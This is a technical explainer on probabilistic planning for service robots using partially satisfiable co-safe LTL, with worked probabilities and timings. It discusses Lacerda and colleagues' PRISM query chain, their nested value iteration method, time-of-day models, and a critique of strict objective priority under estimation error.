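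But this does not help if the robot enters the forbidden spot by accident. The automaton then has no path to its final state, so the robot can make no further progress and the model ends the run. A designer who wants the robot to leave the fire exit and continue its round has to add an objective for that.

In the example, the direct way between two points in the corridor takes the robot to the forbidden spot with probability 0.2, so the robot makes a detour. It completes the task with probability 0.729, which is 0.9³, the probability that all three doors are open. Taking the direct way once before the last room would reduce this to about 0.58 (0.729 × 0.8). The expected time is 11.8 minutes overall, 13.8 minutes when the robot succeeds and 6.42 when it fails. Failed runs are shorter because the robot visits fewer rooms.

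Lacerda and colleagues computed this strategy with a chain of three PRISM queries. The first finds the highest probability of success. The second maximizes progress with that probability as a threshold, and the third minimizes expected time with both optimal values as thresholds. Since each threshold is the best possible value, some deterministic strategy is optimal. The model had only 21,222 states, but the queries took about 9 minutes, and the two with thresholds accounted for nearly all of that time.

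*Nested Value Iteration for Partially Satisfiable Co-Safe LTL Specifications*, by the same researchers (Lacerda, Parker and Hawes), presents a much faster method, which took about 10 seconds on the same problem. It keeps three numbers for each state, one per objective, and updates them together. When comparing two actions, it considers progress only if the probabilities of success are equal, and time only if progress is equal too. Like deletion, the method relies on testing whether computed numbers are exactly equal.

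*Probabilistic planning with formal performance guarantees for mobile service robots* (Lacerda, Faruq and colleagues, 2019) extends the approach to real robots and uses probabilities that change with the time of day. In one example, the robot gets through a corridor with probability 0.7 in the morning but only 0.6 at lunchtime, when the area is crowded. The program builds a new model for the time when the robot will do its task.

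When probabilities are estimated from experience, strict priority can make a robot take a much slower route because of a difference that may be only estimation error. Suppose one corridor takes 1 minute with an estimated success probability of 0.990, and another takes 10 minutes with 0.991. The robot always chooses the slow corridor, although the expected difference would reach two standard errors only after about 75,000 crossings of each. Lacerda and colleagues write that adding slack to their algorithm would be straightforward but would make little difference, because their three objectives are closely related. That is plausible for success and progress, which usually rise together, but less convincing for time, since a slack of 0.002 on the success probability would save the robot 9 minutes in this example.
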